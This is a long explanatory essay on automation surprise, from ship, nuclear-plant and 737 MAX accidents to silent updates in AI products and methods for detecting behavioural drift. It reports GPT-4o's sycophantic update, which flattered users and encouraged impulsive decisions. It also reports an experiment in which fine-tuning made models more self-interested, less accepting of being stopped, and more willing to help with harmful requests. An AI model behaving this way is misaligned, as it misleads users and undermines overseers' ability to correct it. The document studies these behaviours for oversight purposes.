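Operators at another plant, Davis-Besse, had the same misunderstanding in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open. They also interfered with the emergency pumps, apparently because the level in the pressurizer was rising. The reactor was running at only 9 percent power, and a backup valve stopped the leak after about 20 minutes. The reactor's manufacturer and the regulator both investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should do if it happened again.

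| Condition | Royal Majesty | Three Mile Island |
|---|---|---|
| System acts without an immediately preceding instruction | Met: the receiver switched to dead reckoning | Partly met: the valve opened and the pumps started automatically, but the leak continued because a part had broken |
| Gaps in the mental model | Met: the officers probably did not know that their alarm could miss this failure | Met: the operators feared too much water when the reactor had too little |
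| Weak feedback | Met: a one-second chirp and small letters in another room | Met: the light showed the command to the valve, not its position |

The two cases suggest that the account applies outside aviation. They are a weak test of how well the conditions predict surprise, because both are famous for ending badly. The second condition is also easy to meet in hindsight, since after almost any accident investigators can find something the operators did not know. A stronger test would compare situations where all three conditions hold with others where only one or two do. Even then, the conditions would predict surprises rather than disasters, since Woods and Sarter note that most of these breakdowns have no significant consequences, largely because skilled people make up for them.

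### Individual failure or shared sensemaking?

An officer who reports a buoy he has not seen is plainly at fault, but researchers disagree about how to judge whether his conduct explains the grounding. *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) compares a model from each side.

In Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model, the problem lies with the individual user. When a system works well for a long time, its user comes to trust it too much, pays less attention to it and loses track of what is happening. The model assumes there is a best way to divide one's attention, against which an observer can judge the user's performance. On this view, the Royal Majesty's officers stopped cross-checking because the GPS had served them well for years.

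The rival model, by Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016), treats surprise as part of sensemaking, people's continuous effort to fit what they observe to what they expect. They interpret new information through their current understanding, and may overlook signs that do not fit until the mismatch becomes too large. De Boer and Dekker place this model in a tradition that studies the crew and the machine as one system. On this view, the chief officer's mistake about the buoy was a reasonable reading of an ambiguous radar target, because the chart, the map and the silent alarm all supported it.

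The two models lead to different predictions about what pilots will report after a surprise. De Boer and Dekker tested these predictions by surveying 200 airline pilots, recruited through the Dutch pilots' association, pilots' websites and preflight briefings. The pilots had a median of 7,500 flying hours. The researchers asked them to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and 180 described such an event. The percentages for causes below are shares of these 180 events, and pilots could name more than one cause.

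| Question | Prediction if the problem is too much trust | Prediction if the problem is sensemaking | What pilots reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did your trust in the system fall? | Yes, perhaps considerably | Not necessarily | 59% no change; 9% a score of 4 or more on a six-point scale |
| Who discovered the surprise? | An alerting system or a colleague | The pilot | 89% the pilot; 7% an alerting system; 5% the other pilot |
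| What caused it? | Too much trust or poor awareness of the situation | Lack of knowledge about the automation | 63% system malfunction; 24% wrong manual input; 21% too much trust; 19% lack of knowledge; 14% poor awareness |

De Boer and Dekker conclude that the sensemaking model fits on all three counts. The result on trust is the most persuasive, because a single surprise evidently does not reduce most pilots' trust in the automation. But the survey did not measure how closely pilots monitored the automation, and De Boer and Dekker note that researchers have not established a strong link between how much people say they trust a system and how often they check it. A pilot whose trust never changed may have been checking too little both before and after the surprise.

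The result on discovery is less convincing, because asking pilots about the last time they exclaimed "What is it doing now?" will tend to bring to mind problems they noticed themselves. None of the Dutch pilots credited an air traffic controller with noticing the problem, whereas controllers noticed first or at the same time in a fifth of Trippe and Mauro's incident reports. Pilots may also prefer to remember solving the problem themselves, a possibility that De Boer and Dekker acknowledge but consider slightly far-fetched.

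The evidence on causes barely distinguishes between the models. Counted by event, as in the table, too much trust was a slightly more common cause than lack of knowledge. De Boer and Dekker report 12 percent for too much trust and 19 percent for lack of knowledge, but these figures aren't comparable because the first is a share of all 315 reasons that pilots gave and the second is a share of events. When pilots rated how often each factor plays a part in surprises generally, lack of knowledge scored slightly higher, at 3.1 against 2.9 on a six-point scale.

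De Boer and Dekker's argument about causes therefore depends on the 63 percent of pilots who blamed a system malfunction. They count these answers as signs of poor understanding, arguing that certified aircraft systems seldom fail, so most of these pilots had probably seen normal behavior that they did not understand. This is plausible, because when Trippe and Mauro could identify the source of a surprise, they traced it to the automation or other equipment in only 24 percent of cases and to pilots' actions in 66 percent. But they studied different pilots and incidents, and the reports they used rarely included what maintenance staff later found. An action that causes a surprise may also be a slip and not a sign of ignorance.

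The survey is more useful as a measure of how common surprises are. In an earlier analysis of the same answers, *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts (2017) estimated that each pilot has about three a year and that they rarely have serious consequences. Only one pilot in the sample reported damage to the aircraft. But these figures rely on volunteers' recollections, and pilots who had a surprise to report may have been more willing to take part. The survey also misses every gap that nobody discovered, such as the one on the Royal Majesty, which its officers could not have reported at ten o'clock that evening because they had not yet noticed it.

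### What each view implies for remedies

If the trouble lies mainly in how individuals monitor automation, the remedy is to train them to resist complacency and require them to check the automation against independent evidence. Some of the NTSB's recommendations after the grounding took this approach. The agency urged the cruise line to make sure that officers use more than one source of position information and report any important buoy they fail to find, and to review the officers' performance periodically.

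Those who see surprise as a product of the whole system want to change the automation and its displays. Woods and Sarter call for simpler modes, and for displays that emphasize changes, show what should happen next and let a pilot spot an abnormal pattern at a glance. They also want automation to signal trouble before it reaches its limits. They doubt that telling pilots to look harder at the existing mode labels does much good. Adding another alarm for each new problem would not help either, because crews would have more signals to sort through at the worst moment, as the operators did at Three Mile Island.

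Rankin and colleagues also recommend that crews practice with ambiguous and conflicting information, so that they get used to revising their view of a situation. But training cannot prepare crews for every surprise. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, discusses an accident in which the crew had no relevant training, written guidance or documentation and were unlikely to have met the problem in service, so diligence could not have taught them what they needed to know.

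Other remedies lie outside the cockpit. Trippe and Mauro found that 52 percent of the surprises they traced to pilots' actions began while the pilots were trying to follow an air traffic control instruction, often by reprogramming the route. They suggest restructuring arrival and approach procedures so that crews have fewer late changes to enter.

The investigators considered how several measures would have changed the outcome of the grounding, which allows a comparison of the two approaches. A connected external alarm would have alerted the officers shortly after they left Bermuda, whether or not they suspected anything. Comparing the GPS with Loran-C would have exposed the error as it grew, but only if someone had made the comparison. Confirming the buoys would have worked only in the last few hours. The alarm would have required the least from the crew, but it could detect only a failure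 that its designers had foreseen, whereas regular checks against an independent source can also catch unforeseen failures. The NTSB proposed automating part of this checking with autopilots that compare several position receivers and alert the crew when they disagree.

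## Outdated mental models

The officers of the Royal Majesty did not know that their GPS receiver had switched to dead reckoning. But the receiver had always been able to do this, and an officer who knew what "DR" meant could have discovered the switch by looking at the receiver in the chart room. In mode confusion, a person is wrong about the state of a machine whose rules they could have learned, so a good enough display can correct the mistake.

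A person with an outdated mental model is wrong about the rules a system follows. If her model matches version 1 and the manufacturer installs version 2, she may read the current state s correctly and still expect f₁(x, s) when the system produces f₂(x, s). A clearer display of s won't correct her prediction and may make her more confident in it.

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, show how much outdated mental models can matter. The MAX was a new version of a familiar aircraft, rather than an update to one that pilots already flew, and pilots brought their knowledge of the old version with them.

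### What MCAS added to the 737

The MAX's engines are larger than those of its predecessor, the 737 NG, and sit higher and farther forward. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020) explains in its review that in a few unusual conditions, such as the approach to a stall, these engines would make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing solved the problem with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It tilts the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down, so the pilot has to pull harder on the column. It operates only when the pilot is flying by hand, the flaps are up, and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) is high.

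According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' account of the first crash, MCAS was also meant to make the MAX handle so much like the NG that pilots could switch to it without simulator training. So Boeing added MCAS partly to keep pilots' existing mental models correct.

Pilots and automatic systems can both adjust, or "trim," a 737's stabilizer. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupts any nose-down trim, which gives a pilot a quick way to stop a runaway stabilizer. But MCAS has to push the nose down while the pilot is pulling back, so Boeing disabled this cutout whenever MCAS was active.

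On the Boeing 737 NG, pulling back on the column while the stabilizer is trimming nose-down by itself always stops the stabilizer. On the MAX, the same pull stops it when the autopilot is doing the trimming, but not when MCAS is. A pilot relying on an accurate mental model of the NG would therefore wrongly expect the pull to stop MCAS from trimming on the MAX, even if he knew exactly how the flaps and autopilot were set.

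### What pilots were not told

KNKT found that neither the flight crew manuals nor the training mentioned MCAS. Boeing was relying on skills that pilots already had. Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, or follow the runaway stabilizer procedure and shut off the stabilizer motor with two cutout switches. NG pilots had memorized that procedure, but the course for moving to the MAX did not cover it again.

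Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond to an unwanted MCAS command within three seconds and then trim the aircraft back to normal. When it tested this assumption in a simulator, it moved the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees, although MCAS could move it by 2.5 degrees at low speed. It did not simulate a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, which would have set off other alarms at the same time. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one because they expected pilots to undo each in turn.

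The MAX differed from the NG in another way that pilots didn't expect. Pilots trained on earlier 737s knew the message "AOA DISAGREE," which appears when the left and right angle-of-attack sensors give different readings. Boeing meant it to be standard on the MAX too, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft whose owners had chosen an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the error, decided that it did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for the next display software update. Until then, a pilot who saw no message could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the sensors agreed.

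### The two accidents

On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX left Denpasar for Jakarta with a newly fitted left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS used only that sensor and pushed the nose down repeatedly. The crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem. A third pilot in the observer seat warned them that the aircraft was diving, and the captain eventually used the cutout switches. They flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand.

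The captain wrote an entry in the maintenance log but did not mention the runaway stabilizer or the cutout switches. The next morning, the aircraft took off as Lion Air Flight 610 with a different crew. The new captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, started at liftoff and didn't stop. The crew then saw messages that the left and right airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. MCAS activated only later, when they raised the flaps.

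The captain pulled back within two seconds, but the stabilizer moved nose-down for ten seconds in total before he used the trim switches. Any pilot pulls back when the nose drops, so his pull does not prove that he was counting on the old cutout. For several minutes he kept the aircraft flying by undoing each MCAS command with the switches. He then handed control to the first officer without mentioning these corrections.

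The first officer applied much less trim. One MCAS activation moved the trim indicator from 5.4 to 3.4 units, and he brought it back only to 3.6. The force on the column eventually reached 103 pounds, above the 75 pounds that regulations allow for a short two-handed pull, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

KNKT also criticized the repair of the sensor, the incomplete log entry, the crew's coordination and the first officer's training, so an outdated mental model was one of several causes. Much of the pilots' older knowledge was still correct, and the captain's habit of trimming when the control column felt heavy worked as long as he kept doing it.

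Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give crews a revised procedure for a runaway stabilizer. The agency was partly reassured by the Denpasar flight, which it thought showed that an average crew could handle the failure without prior warning. But one flight with a third pilot in the cockpit was weak evidence for that. On March 10, 2019, another faulty sensor reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed shortly after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board.

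The second accident suggests that telling pilots about MCAS may not have been enough, since a pilot can know a rule and still fail to recognize when to apply it. Barshi, Degani and colleagues write in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that the Ethiopian crew "supposedly knew about MCAS" and had reviewed how to disable it. They also point out that the confusion on the Lion Air flight began before MCAS activated, because the stick shaker was warning of a stall while the aircraft was climbing normally.

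### A new rule that looks like a mode error

Barshi and colleagues classify the MAX's column cutout as a mode problem. The same pull on the column sometimes stops the stabilizer and sometimes doesn't, and nothing shows the pilot which system is moving it. This resembles the cruise control that looked the same in two states but responded differently in each.

They are right about the design, but the Lion Air pilots' mental model also lacked a state that the new version of the aircraft had added. The pilots had never heard of MCAS, so they could not consider that it might be active. A driver who forgets that the cruise control is on, by contrast, can remember it when the car jolts forward.

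The two descriptions also point to different remedies. Barshi and colleagues suggest a prominent indication of the mode, an alert, or better education. An "MCAS ACTIVE" light would fully solve the problem for a pilot who knows what MCAS does but has lost track of it. A pilot who has never heard of MCAS would at least see from the light that something unfamiliar was happening, but he would still have to work out what to do in a few seconds.

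### Changing the pilots and changing the aircraft

The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, 2019, and cleared it to fly again on November 18, 2020.

| | As first delivered | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | MCAS used one angle-of-attack sensor | MCAS compares both, and ignores them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Repetition | MCAS could activate again five seconds after the pilot released the trim switch | MCAS activates once each time the angle of attack becomes high |
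| Limit | Each command moved the stabilizer further, wherever it already was | MCAS stops while the pilot can still control the nose with the column alone |
| AOA DISAGREE message | Worked only with the optional indicator | Works on every MAX |
| Manuals and training | Did not mention MCAS | Eight new or revised procedures, and required ground and flight training that covers MCAS |

The two ways to remove a mismatch between m and f are to teach people the new rule and to make the machine behave as they already expect. The last row of the table shows the first approach: responding to KNKT's findings in October 2019, Boeing promised manuals and training that would give every pilot the information needed to fly the MAX safely. The limit on MCAS takes the second approach, so a pilot who pulls back on the column can again keep control of the aircraft, whether or not he remembers why the nose dropped.

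The FAA required both, and it did not want safety to depend on how quickly a crew carried out a procedure. That seems to be the right lesson from the Ethiopian accident. The new software also changed how MCAS behaved, so a pilot who had learned after the first crash that it returns five seconds after each correction now had an outdated mental model. This was harmless, because the pilot would be prepared for a danger that no longer existed.

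### Driver assistance updated over the air

A carmaker can alter thousands of cars overnight, whereas aircraft designs change slowly and regulators review the changes. On October 23, 2021, Tesla sent software version 2021.36.5.2 to customers who were testing FSD Beta. According to Tesla's recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, the update introduced a communication error between two computer chips. The error could cause false collision warnings and emergency braking when nothing was in the way. Tesla began withdrawing the update within hours of the first complaints and released a corrected version two days later. The recall covered 11,704 cars.

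For those two days, drivers had an outdated idea of what emergency braking meant. Before the update, hard braking was good evidence of an obstacle, so a sensible driver would let the car stop. After the update, hard braking might itself be the fault, and another car might be close behind. Drivers could not have distinguished a real obstacle from a fault just by knowing that FSD Beta was on. Re-testing the steering on familiar roads, a common habit among careful owners, would not have helped either, because the update had changed a different function.

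Knowing a car's software version may not be enough to predict how it will respond. In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars to add controls against misuse of Autosteer. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy the following April, after further crashes. The agency noted that part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and that a driver could easily reverse it. Two cars with the same software might therefore respond differently to the same inattentive driver.

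### Automation that adapts as it runs

Some systems change their behavior without an update. Adaptive automation moves tasks between the person and the machine during use, usually to keep the person's workload manageable. For example, a console for supervising drones might take over route planning when more than six alerts are waiting for the operator. This is an indirect mode change, and the operator can learn the rule. The number of waiting alerts determines s, and f stays the same.

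Now suppose the console also adjusts the threshold according to how well each operator has been coping. One operator's threshold is six alerts on Monday and four by Friday. She has learned to expect the handover at the seventh alert, so she will be surprised when it comes at the fifth, even though she has counted correctly and nobody has updated the software. A colleague on the next shift may have a threshold of eight.

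Each threshold still defines a different rule, and so a different version v. But these versions don't help overseers interpret test results as versions usually do. When the rule changes a little every day, a test from last month describes a system that is no longer in use.

Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, explain how the EU's AI Act treats high-risk systems that continue to learn. If the provider specified and documented the changes in advance, as part of the original assessment, the system still counts as the one that was assessed. An unplanned change that affects compliance with the Act, or any change to the system's intended purpose, requires a new assessment. This rule is workable for regulators, but a system can behave in many different ways while legally remaining the same version. Ferrario and Hatherley note that changes within the permitted range can still alter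 how far people ought to rely on the system.

An overseer needs a more practical definition. She could give the system the same set of cases each week and compare its answers. As long as they match, she can treat the system as one version for cases of that kind, whatever the manufacturer calls it. When they stop matching, some of what she has learned about the system no longer applies. The drone operator could do this with a few staged backlogs of alerts. The method tests only the cases in the set, so it would miss a change like the one at the Seattle driver's lane divider unless the set included that junction.

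### Update opacity

An overseer who finds such a difference will want to know why it occurred. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave the name "update opacity" to cases in which experts who inspect a model cannot say why, in general, its current version predicts y from an input x when a previous version predicted z from the same input.

Hatherley contrasts update opacity, which concerns the relation between two versions of a model, with inference opacity, in which experts cannot say why a single version predicts y from x at all. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a model too complex for anyone to follow, and lowers the passing score from 700 to 680. An applicant who scores 690 was refused last month and is accepted now. The lower passing score explains the change, so the update is clear even though nobody can say why she scores 690. Update opacity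 cannot occur without inference opacity, because experts who could fully explain both outputs could also explain the difference. This fits Hatherley's description of update opacity as a subtype of inference opacity.

Common explanation tools therefore don't show how a model has changed. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the current model's diagnosis, but not how the previous version would have interpreted the same image. Hatherley suggests developing tools that compare versions directly, but warns that they would probably only approximate the real reasons, as existing tools do, and would give busy people more to read.

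Update opacity is also different from having an outdated mental model. After a few frightening mornings, the Seattle driver knew what his car would do at the divider, so his mental model was up to date, but he still couldn't say why the car had changed. The Lion Air pilots' mental model was out of date, even though Boeing's engineers could have explained exactly why the MAX responded differently from the NG.

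Hatherley argues that update opacity makes outdated mental models last longer. On this view, people who cannot see why a system has changed will take longer to adjust their expectations and will make avoidable mistakes in the meantime. This prediction is plausible, but people may also adjust quickly without an explanation if the new behavior is frequent and obvious.

### Change over time and differences between sites

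Hatherley illustrates the problem with a doctor who enters a patient's details into a diagnostic system and receives diagnosis x. The developer then updates the system, and it returns diagnosis y for a second patient who matches the first in every relevant respect. Hatherley calls this change in one system over time "diachronic evolution".

In his other example, the doctor works at two hospitals that use the same product, and each hospital updates its copy with its own patients' data. On the same day, the same details produce x at one hospital and y at the other. This is synchronic variation, a difference between copies at one time. It arises only if the copies are updated separately, using different data or the same data in a different order.

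A change over time makes a person's own experience with a system less reliable, while a difference between sites also makes other people's advice less reliable. A colleague's warning that the system overlooks a certain fracture may be true at her hospital but not at yours. The airline whose 737s ran three slightly different software versions had this problem in the early 1990s, and so did MAX pilots, because the AOA DISAGREE message worked at some airlines and not at others.

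In either case, the doctor has to decide which diagnosis to believe. Hatherley points out that an update that improves a system overall can make it worse for some patients, so the latest version is not always more reliable. He worries that tired doctors will accept the newest answer because it is the newest. Doing so might be reasonable if the doctor had no other information, but she has also examined the patient, and the disagreement between versions is a good reason to look again.

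### Three ways the reason can be missing

Hatherley's original definition concerns what experts can work out by inspecting a model. Ferrario and Hatherley shift the emphasis to whether the model's users can get and use enough information to act sensibly on changes in the model, and describe three ways this can fail.

Sometimes nobody can compare a system's current version with its earlier one, because the developer neither logged the change nor kept the earlier version. The drone console would have this problem if it overwrote each threshold with the next.

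The information may also exist where the user cannot reach it, perhaps deep in technical documents or in another department. This happened with MCAS, which experts at Boeing could explain but the pilots flying the plane could not. MCAS therefore counts as update opacity under the broader definition, though not under the original one, which excludes changes that experts can explain. The broader definition seems more useful for oversight, since an explanation helps only if it reaches the person who has to act.

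Finally, users may have information about an update but be unable to use it. Ferrario and Hatherley give the example of a clinician who is allowed to read the update documents but cannot realistically do so while treating an emergency. Other users may have time to read the documents but find them too technical or abstract. For example, a loan officer learns nothing useful from being told that overnight retraining changed a model's weights.

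Each failure needs a different remedy. Better records solve the first failure but don't help the clinician. Sending every record to every user would solve the second but make the third worse, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose telling users only about changes large enough to affect how they should rely on the system.

### Do people get an easier ride?

Hatherley considers the objection that it is a double standard to worry about changes in advice only when the adviser is a machine. Human experts also change their minds, often without telling anyone. A patient who asks a specialist the same question two years apart may get two different answers. Medical bodies regularly revise their guidelines for diseases such as diabetes and cancer, and many doctors who follow the new version do not know the reasons for it.

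His first reply is that unexplained changes cause trouble wherever they occur. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, health workers grew confused and distrustful as advice on protective equipment kept changing without clear reasons. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the human cases show that the problem is harmless. He also concedes part of the objection, because his reply implies that guideline writers should explain their revisions too.

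Hatherley then argues that machines are worse, partly because a person can answer questions. A doctor can ask the specialist what changed, and the answer may be a new trial or a detail in the patient's history. People sometimes invent reasons for their decisions afterward, but a colleague can at least check whether the trial exists. He has in mind diagnostic models that only return a prediction. A chatbot can answer the doctor's question, but its answer isn't much use unless it has a record of what the earlier version did and why the developer changed it.

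Hatherley also claims that machines are less stable than human experts. A small update can greatly change a model's response to a particular input, whereas an expert who learns one new fact usually changes only related opinions. This matters a great deal for mental models, because a doctor who hears that a colleague has read a new paper on asthma can guess which of their opinions might have changed. But Hatherley gives no measurements of how often experts contradict themselves, and the difference in stability must vary with the model and the update. Developers can reduce it by choosing compatible updates.

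His last argument is that one model may influence millions of decisions, while a specialist sees a limited number of patients. This counts against the comparison with individual experts but not the one with guidelines, which can also affect millions of people at once. A more important difference between guidelines and models is that a doctor can compare the old and new editions of a guideline and see which recommendations changed, even if neither gives a reason. Comparing two versions of a model requires running both on the same cases, which a hospital cannot do if it has only the latest version.

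## How deployed AI systems change without their overseers acting

Hatherley's doctor consults a single model, but most people who use AI consult a product built around one. The model's weights are the learned numbers that determine its answers. The developer adds a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message), filters that screen requests, and rules for choosing which of several models responds. Many products also let the model search documents, use tools and keep notes about the user. Any of these parts can change while the product's name and appearance stay the same.

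| What changes | What it most resembles | What the overseer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A new version | Often only the answers themselves, if the name stays the same |
| System prompt | A new version | Usually nothing, unless the developer publishes the prompt |
| Safety filter | A mode change when it acts on a request; a new version when the developer retrains it | A refusal or a notice, if the developer provides one |
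| Routing between models | A mode change | The name of the model that answered, if the product displays it |
| Tools and retrieval | A new version when someone replaces a tool; continuous adaptation when the searched documents change | Perhaps a list of tools and documents used, but rarely what is different about them |
| Memory and accumulated context | Continuous adaptation | The conversation so far, and sometimes a list of stored notes |

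### A new model under an old name

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT but kept the name GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the update on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. The new model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to restrain it. On Monday, it began moving everyone back to the previous model, which took about a day.

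Someone who used ChatGPT on Wednesday, Saturday and Monday morning of that period therefore got three different systems, all called GPT-4o. By the following Wednesday she had the first one again.

Suppose a user had learned that GPT-4o usually objected to her weaker plans. Its approval was then some evidence that a plan was sound. After an update made the model more sycophantic, its approval looked the same but was much weaker evidence. Tesla drivers whose cars began braking for no reason had a similar problem, because they had learned to read braking as a signal and its meaning had changed. The notes ChatGPT stored about the user may also have mattered. OpenAI found that in some cases a user's stored memory made the sycophancy worse, so two people using the same version could have experienced different amounts of it.

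OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later admitted that it had put too little in its release notes. People learned what had happened from *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a notice OpenAI published after withdrawing the update. The update was very nearly silent. It was also not a rare event, as OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year since its launch.

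### The same model in a changed product

A product can also get worse while its model stays the same. In March and April 2026, Claude Code users complained about the quality of its work. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The changes did not affect customers who used the same models through Anthropic's API, the interface that other programs use.

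On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before acting, from high to medium. Users could see the setting and raise it again, so this was a mode change, but one the company made for them. Anthropic explained the change in a dialog box and later added a notice at startup. Most users stayed on medium anyway, and the company restored the higher default on April 7.

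The March 26 change was harder to see. During a session, Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning, which lets it check why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away, but because of a bug, the software kept clearing it on every later turn.

An update to Claude Code introduced a bug that affected sessions left idle. Two developers could be using the same model and the same version of Claude Code, but if one took a long lunch, her agent would lose the reasons for its actions and repeat itself all afternoon, while her colleague's worked normally. As with Degani's cruise control, the behavior depended on an earlier step that the screen did not show. The update had also added a state that users had never heard of, as MCAS did. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

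On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final response. The change hurt the quality of Claude's code and lowered scores by 3 percent in one later evaluation. Overseers read the text between actions to follow the agent's progress, so the limit also gave them less feedback. Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

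Anthropic published its explanation on April 23. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) counts seven weeks of silent decline, during which users assumed the problem was on their side. However, those seven weeks begin with the one change Anthropic had announced. The bug went unexplained for four weeks and the new prompt line for one week, and Anthropic's account mentions no earlier notice of either.

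Server faults can have similar effects. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes three that overlapped in August and early September 2025. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system too often selected lower-quality responses. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) reports that the routing fault affected up to 16 percent of requests. Someone using Claude at the time could get a normal answer and then a degraded one under the same model name.

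Anthropic told users about these faults, but late. The earliest began on August 5. A status notice that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) copied to his blog on September 9 listed the affected models and dates, and Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) links to a full technical account published on September 17. The delay was partly because the problem was hard to recognize. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the complaints at first looked like ordinary variation.

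### When a different model answers

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model. Separate AI systems called classifiers check each request. Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead if a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, a request about biology and chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy Fable's abilities into another model. Anthropic said that it would tell users about each switch, and that switches happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

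Automatic model switching is an indirect mode change, because the user asks a question and the system decides which model answers it. The system displays the switch fairly well. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that users see a notice of the switch and a label on the response with the name of the model that wrote it. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation.

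Overseers can identify the current mode more easily than they can predict the next one. The classifiers examine everything the model reads, including stored memories, files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can cause a switch. The conversation then stays on the Opus model until the user changes it back. If an overseer leaves an agent to do some research, one web page could move the rest of the job to a weaker model, which she would see if she checked the label.

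Unless a program's developers have configured a fallback, a blocked API request to Fable returns code 200, the web's usual signal for success, along with a stated reason for stopping. A program that checks only the code would treat the refusal as a completed request.

At launch, Fable also had a safeguard that users could not see. It applied to requests for help in building frontier language models, because Anthropic feared that such help would speed up less careful developers. According to the original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic would make Fable's answers to these requests less effective, without switching models, by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or slightly modifying its weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, according to Fortune (2026).

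Anyone who read the system card could learn that the safeguard existed, but nobody could tell from an answer whether it had acted, so its state was, in Woods and Sarter's terms, unobservable. A researcher who received poor code for a training system might wrongly conclude that the task was too hard for Fable, and apply that conclusion to tasks where the safeguard did not apply.

Anthropic abandoned the hidden version within days, after an outcry. It explained, in a passage Willison also reproduces, that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust takes time, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests. The company now called its choice to hide the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff." According to the June 11 revision of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), such requests now fall back to an Opus model.

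The rules for switching have changed since then. Before bringing Fable back from a suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block a technique described in an outside report. It updated the biology classifier in August, and biology requests now fall back to a newer model, Opus 5. A user who learned in June which questions Fable would answer may have an outdated understanding of the classifier, even if Fable's weights never changed.

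### Measuring drift from outside

The volume of complaints is a poor measure of whether a system has changed. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, analyzed 668,063 Reddit posts about chatbots. The share of negative posts about OpenAI's systems rose from 27 to 46 percent between late 2022 and late 2025, but it would be a mistake to infer that the models became less capable. The study did find that sentiment shifted around many releases, but people who know about a release may be reacting to the news as well as to the system.

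A better way to detect change is to ask a system the same questions at two different times. In the best-known early example, now mainly of historical interest, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that the share of its code that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent. A change in formatting can lower that share even if the model's coding skill has not declined.

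In a more recent comparison, closer to an overseer's situation, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through an alias, a stable name that the developer can point at new versions. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behavior had reversed by the second test. This result comes from Kaplan's (2026) summary in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Kaplan points out that neither this study nor similar ones give the smallest change they could have detected.

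That omission matters because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Kaplan gives the example of a study in which the rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4 to 0.9 percent. If each figure came from 1,000 independent answers, the number of misaligned answers would have risen from four to nine. Two samples from an unchanged model would differ by at least that much about one time in five.

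Chishti and colleagues gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models through the ordinary web interface, running each prompt three to five times. One database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test, then failed one the next day. They took this as a sign of an unannounced change to the servers. But they also found that the same prompt could produce code that passed in one run and failed in another, so a single failure is weak evidence of a change. They acknowledge that an outsider cannot tell whether a different answer came from new weights, a new safety policy, different servers or chance.

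Kaplan's remedy is a null test. The tester draws two independent sets of answers from the same model and compares them in the same way as answers from before and after an update. Any difference should be noise, and its size shows how large a real change must be for the method to detect it. Kaplan wrote 60 questions, each in six wordings, about whether a model seeks unnecessary resources and whether it accepts being stopped or modified. A further 35 questions tested whether it refuses harmful requests. Another AI model sorted the answers.

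One researcher tested a method for detecting behavior changes on two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The method found no shift in a null test, as expected, and could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. To change the models' behavior, he then trained them further on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The harmful advice made them more self-interested and more willing to help with harmful requests.

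Qwen can reason before it answers, and with reasoning switched on it behaved almost as if nothing had happened. Even when three-quarters of its new training data was harmful, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, its behavior worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. If version 1 is the model trained on correct advice and version 2 is the one trained on the mixture, then

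f₁(x, on) ≈ f₂(x, on), but f₁(x, off) ≠ f₂(x, off).

An overseer who tests the new version in one mode may therefore miss a change that appears only in the other. Companies do adjust reasoning effort to save time, as Anthropic did in March 2026, although nothing suggests that its adjustment exposed such a drift.

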